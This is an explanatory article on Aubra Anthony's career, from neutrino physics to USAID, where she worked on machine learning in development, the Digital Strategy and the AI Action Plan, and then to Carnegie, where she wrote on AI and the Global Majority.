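# Aubra Anthony: career and work from USAID to the Carnegie Endowment and after

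## Career: from physics to technology policy and teaching

Aubra Anthony is a technology-policy researcher with a doctorate in physics. Since 2025 she has taught at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. Her policy work is mostly about what happens when digital technology, particularly artificial intelligence, spreads from the rich countries where companies design it to poorer ones that had little say in the design.

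She did that work first at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main US foreign-aid agency until the government closed it in 2025. Her field there was digital development, which covers both using digital technology in aid programmes and helping countries build their own digital systems. Much of her research was on machine learning, which means building software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or decide. By August 2022 she had moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington.

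The fullest account of her career is the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's biography page, *Aubra Anthony*, which lists her posts in order but gives almost no dates. Other documents show that she finished her doctorate in December 2008, was in Colorado by 2009, and joined Tennessee in August 2025. None of them gives a date for her move out of physics or her arrival at USAID.

### Physics

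Anthony took all her degrees at the University of Texas at Austin: a BS in physics, a BA in French and astronomy, and the PhD. Carnegie's biography mentions doctoral work with a "Nobel-prize-winning international neutrino physics experiment", which her dissertation identifies as the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, a tank of heavy water deep in a Canadian mine. The observatory's leader shared the 2015 physics prize for work showing that neutrinos have mass (DOE Office of Science, *A Nobel for Neutrinos*). In *A Search for Time Dependence in Astrophysical Neutrino Sources*, Anthony (2008) looked for a regular rise and fall in the neutrinos arriving from the Sun, which might have revealed oscillations in the solar core. She found none in 7,646 candidate events over 698 days of data. Aharmim, Ahmed and colleagues (2009) published the collaboration's version of the search in *Searches for High Frequency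 Variations in the 8B Solar Neutrino Flux*. That paper lists an "A.E. Anthony" of Texas, by then in Colorado, as an author. The initials alone wouldn't identify her, but the dissertation carries her full name and mentions her coming move to Colorado.

At the University of Colorado she was data analysis coordinator for an international cosmology collaboration, which Carnegie again doesn't name. It was almost certainly POLARBEAR, an experiment in Chile that measures the polarization of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. *The POLARBEAR Experiment* (Kermish, Ade and colleagues, 2012) lists Aubra Anthony by her full name in Colorado's astrophysics department. *A Measurement of the Cosmic Microwave Background B-Mode Polarization Power Spectrum* (Ade, Akiba and colleagues, 2014) lists an A.E. Anthony with two Colorado affiliations as an author.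 The 2014 byline is only weak evidence that she was still a physicist then, since the observations ended in June 2013 and large collaborations often credit people who have already left.

### From privacy research to USAID

Her first step into policy was as a research affiliate with the Center for Science and Technology Policy Research. She then became a Hatfield Scholar at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit that works on digital civil liberties. According to Carnegie, she worked there on surveillance inside the United States, specifically the combination of more powerful surveillance technology and outdated telecommunications policy. Rules written for older techniques can leave newer ones largely unregulated. The Hatfield position is the only job in her policy career that dealt mainly with Americans.

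Anthony entered government through an American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) fellowship programme that places scientists in federal offices. She joined USAID's Global Development Lab and served as the agency's technical lead on the "Data Revolution", a push for more and better data on development, and on the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network of governments, companies and other organisations with the same aim. The work had some continuity with her earlier role coordinating data analysis on a telescope project.

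She rose to strategy and research lead in the Innovation, Technology, and Research Hub, the unit that absorbed the Lab. The World Economic Forum's *Aubra Anthony* gives her title as "Strategy & Research Team Lead, USAID, Technology Division", which looks like the same job. She ran a team of researchers with doctorates who studied trends in digital development and the responsible use of emerging technologies. "Responsible use" was USAID's phrase for weighing a technology's risks and unintended effects while designing, running and evaluating a project. A 2018 report on machine learning in poorer countries came out of this period, followed by the agency's first Digital Strategy and its first AI Action Plan, which USAID's administrator, Samantha Power, launched in May 2022.

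Before she left, Anthony also chaired the Emerging Technology Working Group of the International Development Innovation Alliance, a forum where aid agencies and other funders exchange information about innovation.

### Carnegie, and the case against neutral technology

Carnegie introduced her as a new scholar on 9 August 2022. She joined its Technology and International Affairs Program, which covers subjects from cyber threats and cloud security to biotechnology and digital inclusion. She focused on the human effects of digital technology in emerging markets. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so her publications there express her own views and those of her co-authors.

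In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *New Scholar Spotlight* (2022), a short first-person introduction, Anthony writes that her training in physics had relied on technology being a neutral tool that could deliver "an objectively right or wrong answer". She gradually came to distrust that assumption through her work in policy and international development, and she illustrates the change with a story from Ghana.

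A few years earlier, while at USAID, she had helped with a workshop at Ashesi University meant to help computer science students explore how ideas of trust and fairness in machine learning apply in Ghana. One speaker described an application that used driving data to judge whether drivers were insurable. Its developers had optimized it for suburban America, and it failed miserably in West Africa. Everyone found the story funny, but Anthony was bothered by the implication that people were making consequential decisions at an international scale using designs made with only the United States in mind.

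She gives no technical details, but the model probably learns which driving habits go with insurance claims among the drivers in its data. Frequent hard braking, for example, might indicate a careless driver on a quiet suburban street but mean very little in dense traffic, where everyone brakes hard. Where that link no longer holds, a safe driver may be unable to get insurance even if the software makes no calculation errors.

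Anthony writes that technology "represents choices made by human designers", and that the designers' assumptions, values and worldviews influence those choices. In the insurance case, someone decided which drivers the model should fit, and someone, perhaps a different person, decided that it was suitable for use on another continent.

The story is weak evidence. Anthony heard it from a speaker, and she doesn't name the company or the country, or quantify the failure. The story also doesn't quite support her conclusion. A sceptic could accept that the model failed and still call the underlying method neutral, because retraining it on Ghanaian drivers might fix the problem. The essay contains part of a reply, which is that the retraining tends not to happen. Anthony argues that technologists and policymakers in advanced economies too often treat the circumstances of people in less-developed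 countries as "an afterthought". On that reading, the dispute over neutrality is partly about words, and it matters more who has the power and the motive to get a tool fixed.

In the same essay, Anthony credits digital tools with "tremendous potential" for growth, innovation and more transparent civic life in developing countries. She also warns of "adverse digital incorporation", which means bringing people into digital systems on terms that leave them worse off, and of the danger that technology will deepen existing inequalities of power within and between countries. She recommends policy that takes account of how societies have struggled to establish trust offline.

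### Titles and advisory roles

Her title at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace changed at least once. An earlier version of her Carnegie biography lists her as a senior fellow. Her contributor note on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, lists her as a nonresident scholar, a title that think tanks generally give to affiliated researchers who are not full-time staff. Carnegie now lists her as "Former Nonresident Scholar" and says that she has left. The order is therefore fairly clear, but no source dates the change of title or her departure. Her main publication from the Carnegie years is a 2024 paper, written with colleagues, on AI and the "Global Majority", a term for the majority of the world's people, who have faced exploitation, racialization or marginalization.

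According to Carnegie's current page, Anthony "currently serves" on the advisory board of AI for the Planet, an initiative on using AI against environmental problems, and on the expert advisory committee of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries are doing on responsible AI. She held both roles at some point during her time at Carnegie, but it is unclear whether she still holds either. The identical sentence was already there when she was a senior fellow, and Carnegie seems to have changed little in the text except her title and a few words about her leaving.

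According to the same biography, organizations including the World Bank, Georgetown Law and Columbia University's school of international affairs have invited Anthony to speak or write on inclusion and ethics in AI.

### The University of Tennessee

The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, Anthony's present employer, announced her appointment in August 2025 in *The College of Emerging and Collaborative Studies (CECS) Welcomes New Faculty* (2025). Her title is "Teaching Assistant Professor, Online". *Aubra Anthony*, an undated World Bank blog author page, gives the same title without "Online".

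The college runs degree programmes that span the university's other colleges and emphasise emerging fields and preparation for work. Its subjects include cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, data science and applied computing. When it hired Anthony, it was also launching online undergraduate degrees and non-credit training with industry partners. She was one of four new online teachers. Unlike Anthony, whose background was in policy, the other three came from technical jobs at the US Centers for Disease Control, Amazon Web Services and IBM.

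In *Non-Tenure Track Online Faculty Positions*, the University of Tennessee, Knoxville advertised for online faculty at the college to create and teach a fully online programme in data science and applied AI. Anthony's title fits that description, and she may well have filled one of those posts, but neither the advertisement nor the announcement confirms it.

"Teaching assistant professor" is a faculty rank, not a graduate teaching assistantship. A later advertisement from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, *Teaching Faculty in Emerging Technologies*, describes the rank for posts starting in August 2026. It is the most junior of three teaching ranks, below teaching associate professor and teaching professor, and requires a PhD or another terminal degree in a related field. The posts are off the tenure track, so they do not lead to a permanent appointment. Faculty teach and do service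 work, and the dean assigns courses according to enrolment. The college expects them to keep up applied scholarship or professional practice, but traditional academic research is "welcome but not required". They also help design courses that connect technical skills with ethics and policy, which is close to what Anthony was doing at Ashesi. Her own contract may differ in its details, since the college hired her a year earlier and for online teaching.

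Her courses and current work are not documented. The college's announcement and the World Bank's page both describe her past research at USAID and Carnegie, but neither lists a course or a current project. Given the terms of the rank, she may have no research programme at the moment, or one she has not yet published.

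## The USAID research on machine learning in poorer countries

Anthony's main research at USAID is *Reflecting the Past, Shaping the Future*, a 98-page report on machine learning in aid work, written with Paul and Jolley. It is for people who fund, manage or advise on such projects, often with no technical training. The three wanted these readers to "ask hard questions and insist on answers they can understand". The evaluator Rick Davies, in a notice with the same title, dates the report to September 2018 and calls it balanced and informative.

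Catalogues list different authors because there are two documents. Amy Paul, Craig Jolley and Anthony wrote the full report, *Reflecting the Past, Shaping the Future*. Jolley, Doshi and Anthony wrote the executive summary, which is a few pages long. The summary links to an article from 12 December 2018, so it came out more than two months after the report. All four writers worked on USAID's Strategy & Research team.

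Neither document shows who wrote which part. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace credits Anthony with leading the research, which fits her job as head of the team, but the ideas weren't hers alone. Paul, who has a doctorate in bioethics and health policy (MeriTalk, *Amy Paul*), was making the central argument in public that May. *5 ways global development professionals can support better practices in AI* (Cheney, 2018) quotes Paul urging people to help shape these tools "whether you know how to code or not".

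### Learning from an unfair past

Most of the report is about supervised learning. A developer supplies past cases with known outcomes, and the software finds a rule that links the facts of each case to its outcome. Paul and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up lender whose past borrowers yield a straight line:

share of payments made on time = 0.2 + 0.0001 × household income

A household with an income of 6,000 should therefore make 80% of its payments on time. For an income of 9,000 the formula gives an impossible 110%, so someone has to know where it stops applying. A realistic model may have thousands of numbers instead of this formula's two, but they also come from past cases, and the accuracy of its predictions depends on new cases being similar to those.

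This causes trouble when the past was unfair. Suppose an employer has long turned women away and uses its old hiring decisions to train a model that scores CVs. The model will give women lower scores, but it will be accurate by the usual test because it correctly predicts whom the employer would have hired. Retraining can make matters worse if the new data cover only recent hires. Nearly all of them will be men, so the data will include few women whose success could prove the low scores wrong.

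Most of the harms that Paul and colleagues describe happened in the United States, as they acknowledge. They expect the same problems wherever inequality is entrenched. That expectation is reasonable, but the report has much less direct evidence of harm from the countries it is about.

### Problems with the data

Jolley and colleagues warn first about data taken out of context, writing that a model trained to read satellite images of Las Vegas may fail in Khartoum or Phnom Penh. In the full report, Paul and colleagues describe a competition to detect buildings in which the winning entries were 89% accurate for Las Vegas and 42% for Khartoum. This gap doesn't quite prove the point about context, because they don't say that the entrants trained only on Las Vegas, and Khartoum's irregular buildings and unpaved roads may simply be harder to read. A better example is a widely used set of land-use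 images whose 21 categories include baseball diamonds, golf courses and tennis courts. A model trained on it would have categories for things that hardly exist in much of the world.

Data also go out of date. The report's example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches and eventually lost its accuracy, partly because Google had improved its search interface. People noticed only because the US Centers for Disease Control kept its own count of cases. If the government had dropped that count to save money, the error might have gone unnoticed. Paul and colleagues call this gradual loss of accuracy "model drift". It is a particular danger in countries where a model is attractive because it could replace an expensive survey.

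Finally, data may measure the wrong thing. Developers often can't observe what they care about, so they measure something else as a proxy. Hospital admissions can stand in for disease, but they leave out sick people who can't reach a hospital. Arrests can stand in for crime, but an arrest requires a police officer to be there. Researchers adapted an earthquake model to predict crime "hotspots", but Paul and colleagues point out that virtually every earthquake gets recorded, whereas many crimes don't. If police patrol mainly poor districts, the model predicts more crime there, so police return and make more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction.

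Phone records, one of the richest sources of data in poor countries, have a similar gap. Women in low- and middle-income countries were on average 26% less likely than men to use mobile internet, and 70% less likely in South Asia. Many customers also switch between several SIM cards to avoid high charges, so a phone number does not reliably represent one person.

### How a sound model can still fail

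A model is opaque when people can't work out how it reached a result, either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow. The report's example is a tool for predicting which American prisoners will reoffend, which one corrections official compared to a "giant correctional pinball machine". A prisoner can hardly contest a score that nobody can explain. Paul and colleagues suggest that a slightly less accurate model may be the better choice if people can understand it.

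Misplaced trust means relying on a model more than its record justifies. Having a person check the results is an incomplete safeguard because some users, as Jolley and colleagues note, trust a model only when it agrees with their own biases. The checker may also be blamed for the model's decisions. MIT D-Lab's *Exploring Fairness in Machine Learning for International Development* (2020) gives the example of a loan officer blamed for an unfair refusal, although the software largely made the decision. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

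An accurate model may also be a poor fit for the decision, for instance because it is too slow or predicts something that doesn't matter. The summary gives no example of this, and the closest one in the full report is famine forecasting. The Netherlands Red Cross built a working model from open data but couldn't beat the experts at FEWS NET, a famine-warning network that USAID funded. Paul and colleagues conclude that the experts should carry on as before.

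The last failure is deliberate misuse. Jolley and colleagues mention security cameras with facial recognition and searches of social media for signs of protest, and they add that many developing countries have weak privacy laws. Making the model more accurate worsens this problem because it helps a government that wants to find dissidents.

### A loan model that is 90% accurate

Paul and colleagues use loans as their running example and distinguish two errors a model can make: approving a borrower who then defaults, and refusing one who would have repaid. A single accuracy figure combines both errors. The following figures are invented to show what it can hide.

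| Invented figures | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 150 |
| Would repay, but the model refuses them | 12 (2%) | 18 (12%) |
| Would default | 200 | 50 |
| Would default, but the model approves them | 68 (34%) | 2 (4%) |
| Correct decisions | 720 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Loans approved | 656 (82%) | 134 (67%) |

In this example, three-quarters of the men and three-quarters of the women would repay a loan. The model is 90% accurate for each sex, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that. Yet it wrongly refuses creditworthy women six times as often as creditworthy men, because its mistakes about women are mostly refusing loans they would repay, while its mistakes about men are mostly approving loans they would not.

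The lender would not easily find this out either. Its accounts would show the 68 men who default, but not that the 18 women would have repaid, because they never get a loan. Paul and colleagues describe a partial solution from Apollo Agriculture, a start-up with USAID funding that lends to small farmers. Apollo sets aside a small part of its lending for applicants its model considers risky, partly to check whether the model is right about them. It presumably loses money on some of those loans.

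Removing gender from the data to prevent bias can make the bias worse. Research in the Dominican Republic found that a credit model that included gender would give significantly more women access to loans than one that left it out. If different habits predict repayment for men and women, a model without gender data mostly learns the pattern of the larger group.

MIT D-Lab's guide for technologists treats bias as something one can calculate and fairness as a judgement that depends on values and circumstances, so measuring the imbalance doesn't settle whether, or how far, to correct it. A lender might deliberately build in a bias towards women to make up for past barriers. Anthony did not write the guide, but she is thanked in it for her help, as are Jolley, Doshi and Paul. Participants in a workshop at Ashesi University are also thanked, apparently the workshop where she heard the story about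 driver insurance.

### Testing the remedies

Jolley and colleagues recommend responsible use, deep local partnerships, wider algorithmic literacy and a local AI workforce. Responsible use is the vaguest of these, because a supplier can agree to it without changing anything.

The questions at the back of the full report are more useful, although Paul and colleagues meant them to start a conversation and warn against using them as a checklist. An aid agency could turn several into contract terms. It could require the supplier to test the model on local data not used in training and to report false positives and false negatives separately for men and women, or for urban and rural areas. It could also ask which variables matter most, and require continued testing after launch and a way for people to contest decisions.

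Those terms would catch the invented loan model if the test included enough people. With only 15 creditworthy women in the sample, a model that wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy women would still show no wrongful refusals about one time in seven. Small groups are therefore the hardest to protect this way, and they are often the ones the agency worries about most.

The case for local partners has better evidence behind it than the other arguments. In Colombia, the International Center for Tropical Agriculture (CIAT) used machine learning to advise farmers on what to plant and when. The rice growers' association already had decades of records. The maize growers' data had too many gaps to use, so CIAT helped them set up a platform where farmers could enter their own. Local agronomists also caught a mistake that more data might not have revealed. The model treated slope and runoff as separate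 influences on the maize crop, when both reflected the water balance.

A local workforce would make such checks easier, but training one takes longer than most aid projects last. Paul and colleagues admit that relying on local talent "isn't always practical". Local developers may also come from the richer, urban part of a country and know little about its villages. Wider algorithmic literacy would help people question a decision, but they would still need someone with the power to change it.

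Better data would help with models that are out of date or come from the wrong place, but it wouldn't settle what to do with an accurate prediction. The report's case study of Harambee, a South African organisation that matches young people with jobs, shows why. Harambee found that most candidates couldn't afford to keep a job more than two taxi rides away. The finding seems to be correct, and acting on it spares people jobs they can't afford to reach. It also means that those in remote townships, where apartheid governments had forced many families to live, rarely get an interview. Harambee also found that people from larger households were more likely to get work, but more data can't determine whether it should rank them lower on the grounds that they need less help.

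### The follow-up guide

USAID's *Managing Machine Learning Projects in International Development* (2023) turns the 2018 advice into steps for project managers. The consultancy Vital Wave wrote it, and Anthony's team managed the work. Anthony is also one of five people thanked for technical comments. The text probably predates 2023, because its introduction dates the agency's 2020 Digital Strategy to "earlier this year".

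The guide has managers rate nine statements from 1 to 5 and add up the scores to see whether machine learning suits their project. Adding the scores is a weakness, because a project could score 1 on whether its data represent the people concerned and still get 41 out of 45 by scoring 5 on everything else. The guide suggests a response to any single rating below 3, which helps if managers check individual ratings as well as the total. The guide is more careful than the 2018 report about bought-in software, warning that an off-the-shelf service may not suit the setting and that the supplier can change it at any time.

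### What has dated

The 2018 report's description of AI is out of date. Paul and colleagues were writing about models that developers train for one task, often on thousands of labelled examples. They repeat a rule of thumb that automation best suits tasks a person can do with less than a second of thought, and they call the cultural sensitivity needed to moderate social media "impossible for today's AI algorithms". General-purpose models now follow long written instructions and take on tasks without a specially built training set, so a shortage of labelled local data is less of an obstacle than it was.

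The warnings about proxies and past discrimination remain more relevant because they concern what the data measure. A stronger model trained on arrests will predict arrests more accurately but still miss crimes the police never saw. Opacity has become harder for buyers to deal with, since an agency that rents a general-purpose model usually can't inspect the training data or choose a simpler version.

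Whether the warning about context still applies to a particular model now has to be measured. A 42% score for Khartoum from before September 2018 does not show how well a current model would perform there, let alone how well it would answer a farmer in Hausa or Amharic. Adapting imported tools remains on the agenda. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) heads its overview of AI in developing countries "Adopt and adapt, then advance". For an agency choosing a model today, the most useful advice from 2018 is probably to test it on data from the place where people will use it.

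## The USAID Digital Strategy and AI Action Plan

The 2018 report gave advice that people at USAID were free to ignore. Anthony then worked on two documents meant to change how the agency ran its programmes. The Digital Strategy of April 2020 was a five-year policy covering all kinds of digital technology. The AI Action Plan of May 2022 was narrower and drew directly on her team's research.

### The two tasks of the Digital Strategy

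The central idea in USAID's *Digital Strategy 2020–2024* (2020) is a country's "digital ecosystem". USAID defines this as the "stakeholders, systems, and enabling environments" that together let people use digital technology to get services, deal with each other or pursue economic opportunities. For example, a mobile-payment service needs a network, rules that allow it to operate, a company able to run it and customers who know how to use it.

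The strategy had two objectives. The first was to use digital technology responsibly in USAID's own programmes to improve their results. For example, a smartphone app helps Tanzanian health workers choose the right treatment for malnourished children. The second was to make each country's digital ecosystem more open, inclusive and secure. USAID cites the example of Liberia, where it and the company CSquared shared the cost of a $12 million fibre network connecting clinics, businesses and government offices in the capital.

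Success at the first task can get in the way of the second. Aid money is usually earmarked for one sector, so a health team might pay for a system to track medicines while an education team pays for another to track textbooks, although the same software could do both. Both projects may succeed and still leave the country with two systems that can't exchange data. According to USAID, separate systems slowed the response to the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa because officials had to compare databases by hand.

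USAID's main remedy was to assess a country's whole digital ecosystem before designing projects there. Staff would carry out Digital Ecosystem Country Assessments and update them every one to two years. The assessments covered topics from infrastructure and cybersecurity to censorship and digital finance. A Digital Ecosystem Fund would give missions, the agency's country offices, money they could spend in any sector and at short notice. Up to 15 missions would try out a new digital development advisor post, and a senior official in Washington would coordinate the work. Most of this depended on funding that USAID had not yet secured.

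The strategy also made digital methods the default. Staff and partners would collect programme data digitally, and USAID would write new rules to make digital payment the normal method under its awards. The strategy allowed exceptions and gave good reasons for them. Some data about vulnerable people are too sensitive to collect at all, and a repressive government may be able to break into a system more easily than an aid group can protect it. In Yemen, a dispute over who controlled aid recipients' biometric data had led to a suspension of food aid. But the default still meant that people had to justify avoiding digital methods rather than using them. A project manager would have to ask for an exception to keep a list of patients on paper, but not to put it in a database.

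USAID also limited countries' choices. It promised to support a "locally owned approach", but added in a footnote that its projects should not support digital schemes that conflict with US trade or national-security policy. Laws requiring companies to store data inside the country were one likely source of conflict. USAID argued that free movement of data helps trade, and that cheap equipment from authoritarian states can enable surveillance. Those may be good reasons, but they were Washington's, and an ecosystem is less locally owned if the donor has already ruled out some of the choices.

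USAID set "illustrative" targets for 2024. It wanted 30 missions to have worked on at least one gap in a country's digital ecosystem, 75 new activities to be using digital technology to achieve measurable results, and internet inclusion to have risen by an average of 30% in target countries. A mission could count toward the first target with a single small project. The last target concerned an outcome that matters to people, but internet use was already growing in much of the world, so USAID would have struggled to show how much of any increase it had caused.

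### Anthony's part in the two policies

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace credits Anthony with leading development of the Digital Strategy, with input from over 100 colleagues in more than 19 Washington offices and 25 missions. USAID confirms most of this in the strategy's acknowledgements, which list her as leader of a seven-person drafting team and count over 130 contributors from 19 bureaus and independent offices and 25 missions.

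A speaker biography in the USAID Alumni Association's *Development Issues Committee* (2024) says that Christopher Burns "spearheaded" the strategy. Anthony led the writing, but Burns directed the agency's Center for Digital Development and the acknowledgements thank him for his guidance, so the two accounts can both be true. Anthony's drafters came from several bureaus, including those for health, economic growth and humanitarian work, so the positions in the strategy may not all be hers. The footnote on trade policy, for example, could have come from almost anyone involved.

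Her role in the AI plan is harder to confirm. USAID's *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2022) credits the Strategy & Research team in its acknowledgements but names no authors. According to Carnegie's biography, she led the translation of the team's research into the plan, which is very plausible, since she ran the team. The plan also contains the sentence "Technology is never neutral", an argument she made under her own name at Carnegie three months later. Many others in the field were making the same argument, so this is weak evidence of her role.

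### From a warning to a commitment

The AI plan has three priorities, and the first two apply the strategy's two tasks to AI. USAID would use AI responsibly in its own programmes, and avoid it where a simpler method would do or the risk was too great. It would also help other countries build up the data, oversight and skilled workforce that responsible use requires. The third priority was to get developing countries into the international bodies that discuss rules for AI, whose members were mostly or entirely rich countries. USAID's motive was strategic as well as democratic, because it hoped its help would make these countries less reliant on AI from "U.S. competitors".

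The plan's commitment on accountability can be traced to USAID's 2018 report, in which Paul, Jolley and Anthony wrote that a decision is accountable when somebody can explain it and somebody can be made to answer for it. They warned that machine learning can undermine both conditions. A human official may be just as biased as a model, but people can sometimes identify the official and complain.

In an annex to the AI plan, under the heading "Displacing accountability", USAID repeats the warning that people affected by a model's decision may be unable to understand or contest it. A footnote elsewhere in the plan cites the pages of the 2018 report that contain the original passage. According to the main text, USAID "must help build mechanisms for accountability" so that local people can uncover harm and get redress. In particular, it should give journalists, human rights advocates and government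 officials the skills and tools to work out when AI has led to an unfair result.

This goes further than the 2018 advice, which was mostly for funders and managers who wanted their projects to be fair. In the plan, USAID also considers companies or ministries that would rather hide a problem, and looks for outsiders who could expose it. Anthony and her Carnegie colleagues made a similar demand of aid agencies in 2024.

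Training these outsiders would probably not have been enough. A journalist first has to know that a model was involved, which USAID admits is often hard to tell. Somebody then needs the power to make the company or ministry change its decision. USAID mentions courts and regulation, but it sets no budget, deadline or numerical target for the accountability work or the plan's other commitments. The plan also opens with a notice that it imposes no legal commitments on the US government, so its commitments are closer to stated intentions.

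### Putting the policies into practice

Carnegie credits Anthony with developing the strategy. Other people carried it out, starting in the middle of a reorganisation. *Former chief innovation officer at USAID has 3 asks for Congress* (Cheney, 2021) reports that USAID dissolved the Global Development Lab, where the strategy's lead drafters worked, in 2020. MeriTalk's *USAID Releases Digital Strategy for Global Development* reports that Mark Green, the administrator whose message introduces the strategy, had left about a week before its release.

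Burns became the agency's first chief digital development officer at the end of 2021, more than a year and a half after the strategy proposed the post. He also remained director for technology, running the division that included Anthony's team. *USAID’s chief digital development officer outlines his priorities* (Cheney, 2022) reports that he thought many of USAID's earlier digital investments had been fragmented or redundant. His priorities for the year included finishing the AI plan. He worried that busy colleagues would see digital development as "just another thing". By March 2024, according to the USAID Alumni Association, he was tracking digital investments across the agency and chairing a monthly council of its bureaus.

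Allana Welch led the team implementing the strategy. According to *Allana Welch*, an undated biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, she spent 2017 to 2020 at the Digital Impact Alliance, where she was global director for the Principles for Digital Development. The principles are nine guidelines for using technology in aid. USAID had helped draft them, and the strategy called for building them into USAID's awards, so Welch already had several years' experience of persuading aid organisations to follow them when she arrived.

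USAID's *Year 1 & Year 2 Annual Report* divides the work into two years of building a foundation within the agency and three years of expansion. Some of the proposals did become real:

- The Digital Ecosystem Fund had a trial run in March 2020, just before the strategy's release. USAID received 21 proposals and funded six missions.
- The country assessments became the "flagship initiative", as USAID's *Digital Strategy* web page puts it.
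- The humanitarian bureau wrote its own digital plan, USAID's *Digital Action Plan* (2022), which has building foundations and protecting data as its first two priorities. The strategy had asked each bureau for a document of this sort.

These are signs that people inside USAID took the strategy seriously, but they do not show that it delivered any aid or improved anyone's life. It is unclear how many of the 2024 targets the agency met.

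### What the inspector general found

Better outside evidence on AI comes from *USAID's Use of Artificial Intelligence in Foreign Assistance* (2024), an unflattering two-page brief by the agency's independent Office of Inspector General. USAID's official inventory of May 2023 listed 14 AI systems, of which two were in use. One scanned X-ray images of airline baggage in South Africa for rhino horn. The other analysed social media posts in Nigeria on topics related to gender.

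Two is surprisingly few, given that USAID had written in the AI plan that promising applications it funded were "proliferating". Perhaps few of them had got beyond the experimental stage. The inventory probably also missed some, since the USAID Office of Inspector General found it incomplete and partly inaccurate. The AI plan had called for systems to identify and monitor the agency's AI projects, but nearly two years later USAID still couldn't produce a reliable list.

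The inspector general also reported that USAID had no formal AI strategy or policy and had not clearly assigned responsibility for AI. The brief lists the AI Action Plan among the agency's resources for guiding AI use and reducing risk, so the inspector general evidently did not count it as a formal strategy.

In partial response, USAID officials said that they had drafted a limited strategy, though not one for the whole agency, and that they were waiting for guidance from the White House budget office before writing a policy. They added that it can be hard to tell AI from other advanced technology. Waiting for the budget office is a fair defence of the missing policy, since the guidance might have forced USAID to rewrite it, but it is a weaker excuse for the unclear responsibilities. The AI plan was mainly about aid programmes and referred questions about the agency's internal use of AI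 to the chief information officer's staff, which may have contributed to the confusion.

The brief doesn't assess whether either of the working systems was accurate or fair. It also doesn't cover the plan's efforts to strengthen oversight in other countries, which would not appear in an inventory of software.

### The closure of USAID

USAID continued to work on AI policy in 2024, its last full year. In a notice titled USAID's *AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024), the agency and the State Department asked the public for help with a guide they had to write under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They published the guide that September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration began dismantling USAID soon afterwards. The agency's website went offline in February, nearly all of its staff lost their jobs, and on 1 July the State Department took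 over the remaining aid programmes.

The five-year Digital Strategy had already ended by then, but the closure removed the people and budgets behind it. The advisors had worked for missions that no longer existed, and the fund had been internal to the agency. Burns's post ended with the agency too. The available biographies of Burns and Welch date from their time at USAID and don't show where either went.

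The State Department was the obvious agency to take over this work, because it had worked on the guide with USAID and the two had jointly led a US government programme on internet access and cybersecurity abroad. It is unclear whether the department adopted either of the policies, kept any of the specialists or continued the country assessments. Taking over an aid project doesn't require the department to keep USAID's rules about AI.

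Copies of the strategy, the AI plan and the 2018 report survive, and other aid agencies could still use them. The country assessments will go out of date sooner. USAID expected them to need updating every year or two, and its own staff were supposed to make the updates.

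## The Carnegie work on AI and the Global Majority

Anthony's main publication at Carnegie is an April 2024 paper about people who are affected by AI systems' decisions but have little say in how those systems work. She had already written about a similar problem with mobile money in Africa, where companies designed security for customers quite different from many of their actual customers.

### Fraud and mobile money

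Cyber resilience is the ability to recover from a digital attack. Discussions of it usually concern banks and other institutions, but Anthony (2023) argues in *Cyber Resilience Must Focus On Marginalized Individuals, Not Just Institutions* that individual customers need it too. She gives the example of Aaliyah, a customer in Nigeria who lost her savings after using a poorly protected card terminal, while her bank lost nothing.

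Many poorer customers share a phone, which makes a PIN less useful, or keep an old one that no longer gets security updates. These are sensible ways to save money, but security designers tend not to expect them. Anthony wants regulators to put more responsibility on banks and phone companies, which often have customers sign away any claim against them. She also calls for stronger technical protections and more research on how fraud affects these customers.

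A year later, Anthony, Sambuli and Sharma (2024) summarised a Carnegie project on the subject in *Security and Trust in Africa's Digital Financial Inclusion Landscape*. They found that security measures can themselves exclude people. For example, Ghana made customers re-register their SIM cards with a new national ID, and the backlog left some at risk of losing phone service. They also criticised donors for basing training on the threats most common in Western economies, when a small African firm may instead need money for a specialist or a software licence.

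The paper puts the cost of cybercrime in Africa at about $4 billion a year and equates this with a 10% cut in the continent's GDP, which can't be right. African GDP is in the trillions of dollars, so $4 billion would be nearer 0.1%.

Anthony's contributor page on Lawfare lists no articles.

### Why "Global Majority"

*Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) introduced a series of Carnegie papers. The project aimed to amplify views from groups and regions with little representation in global discussions about AI, according to its Carnegie Endowment web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Global Majority*. Anthony's co-authors were Lakshmee Sharma, a Carnegie research analyst who studies the social and economic effects of technology, and Elina Noor, a scholar in Carnegie's Asia Program who works on Southeast Asia.

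The paper uses "Global South" for states and institutions and "Global Majority" for people and communities, wherever they live. It makes this distinction because many of the harms it describes come from unequal power, which also exists inside rich countries. One example is a biased algorithm in the United States that cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half.

Other writers don't always keep to this distinction. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) cite the paper when discussing poorer countries' dependence on AI designed for other places, but they define the Global Majority as a set of countries, which would leave out the American patients.

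### Consumers and producers

A few companies, mostly American, make much of the world's AI. Whoever builds a model decides what it should optimise, which tests it must pass and which errors matter most, such as whether false alarms or missed cases are worse in a tuberculosis test. Anthony and colleagues conclude that countries which mostly consume AI have to accept other people's judgements about what counts as a good result, and that the models are often "air-dropped in" with too little help to adapt them.

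Complaining to the company is also hard. Multinationals tend to keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, while their regional offices handle sales and operations. A person in Nairobi harmed by a model may therefore reach an employee whose job is unrelated to the problem.

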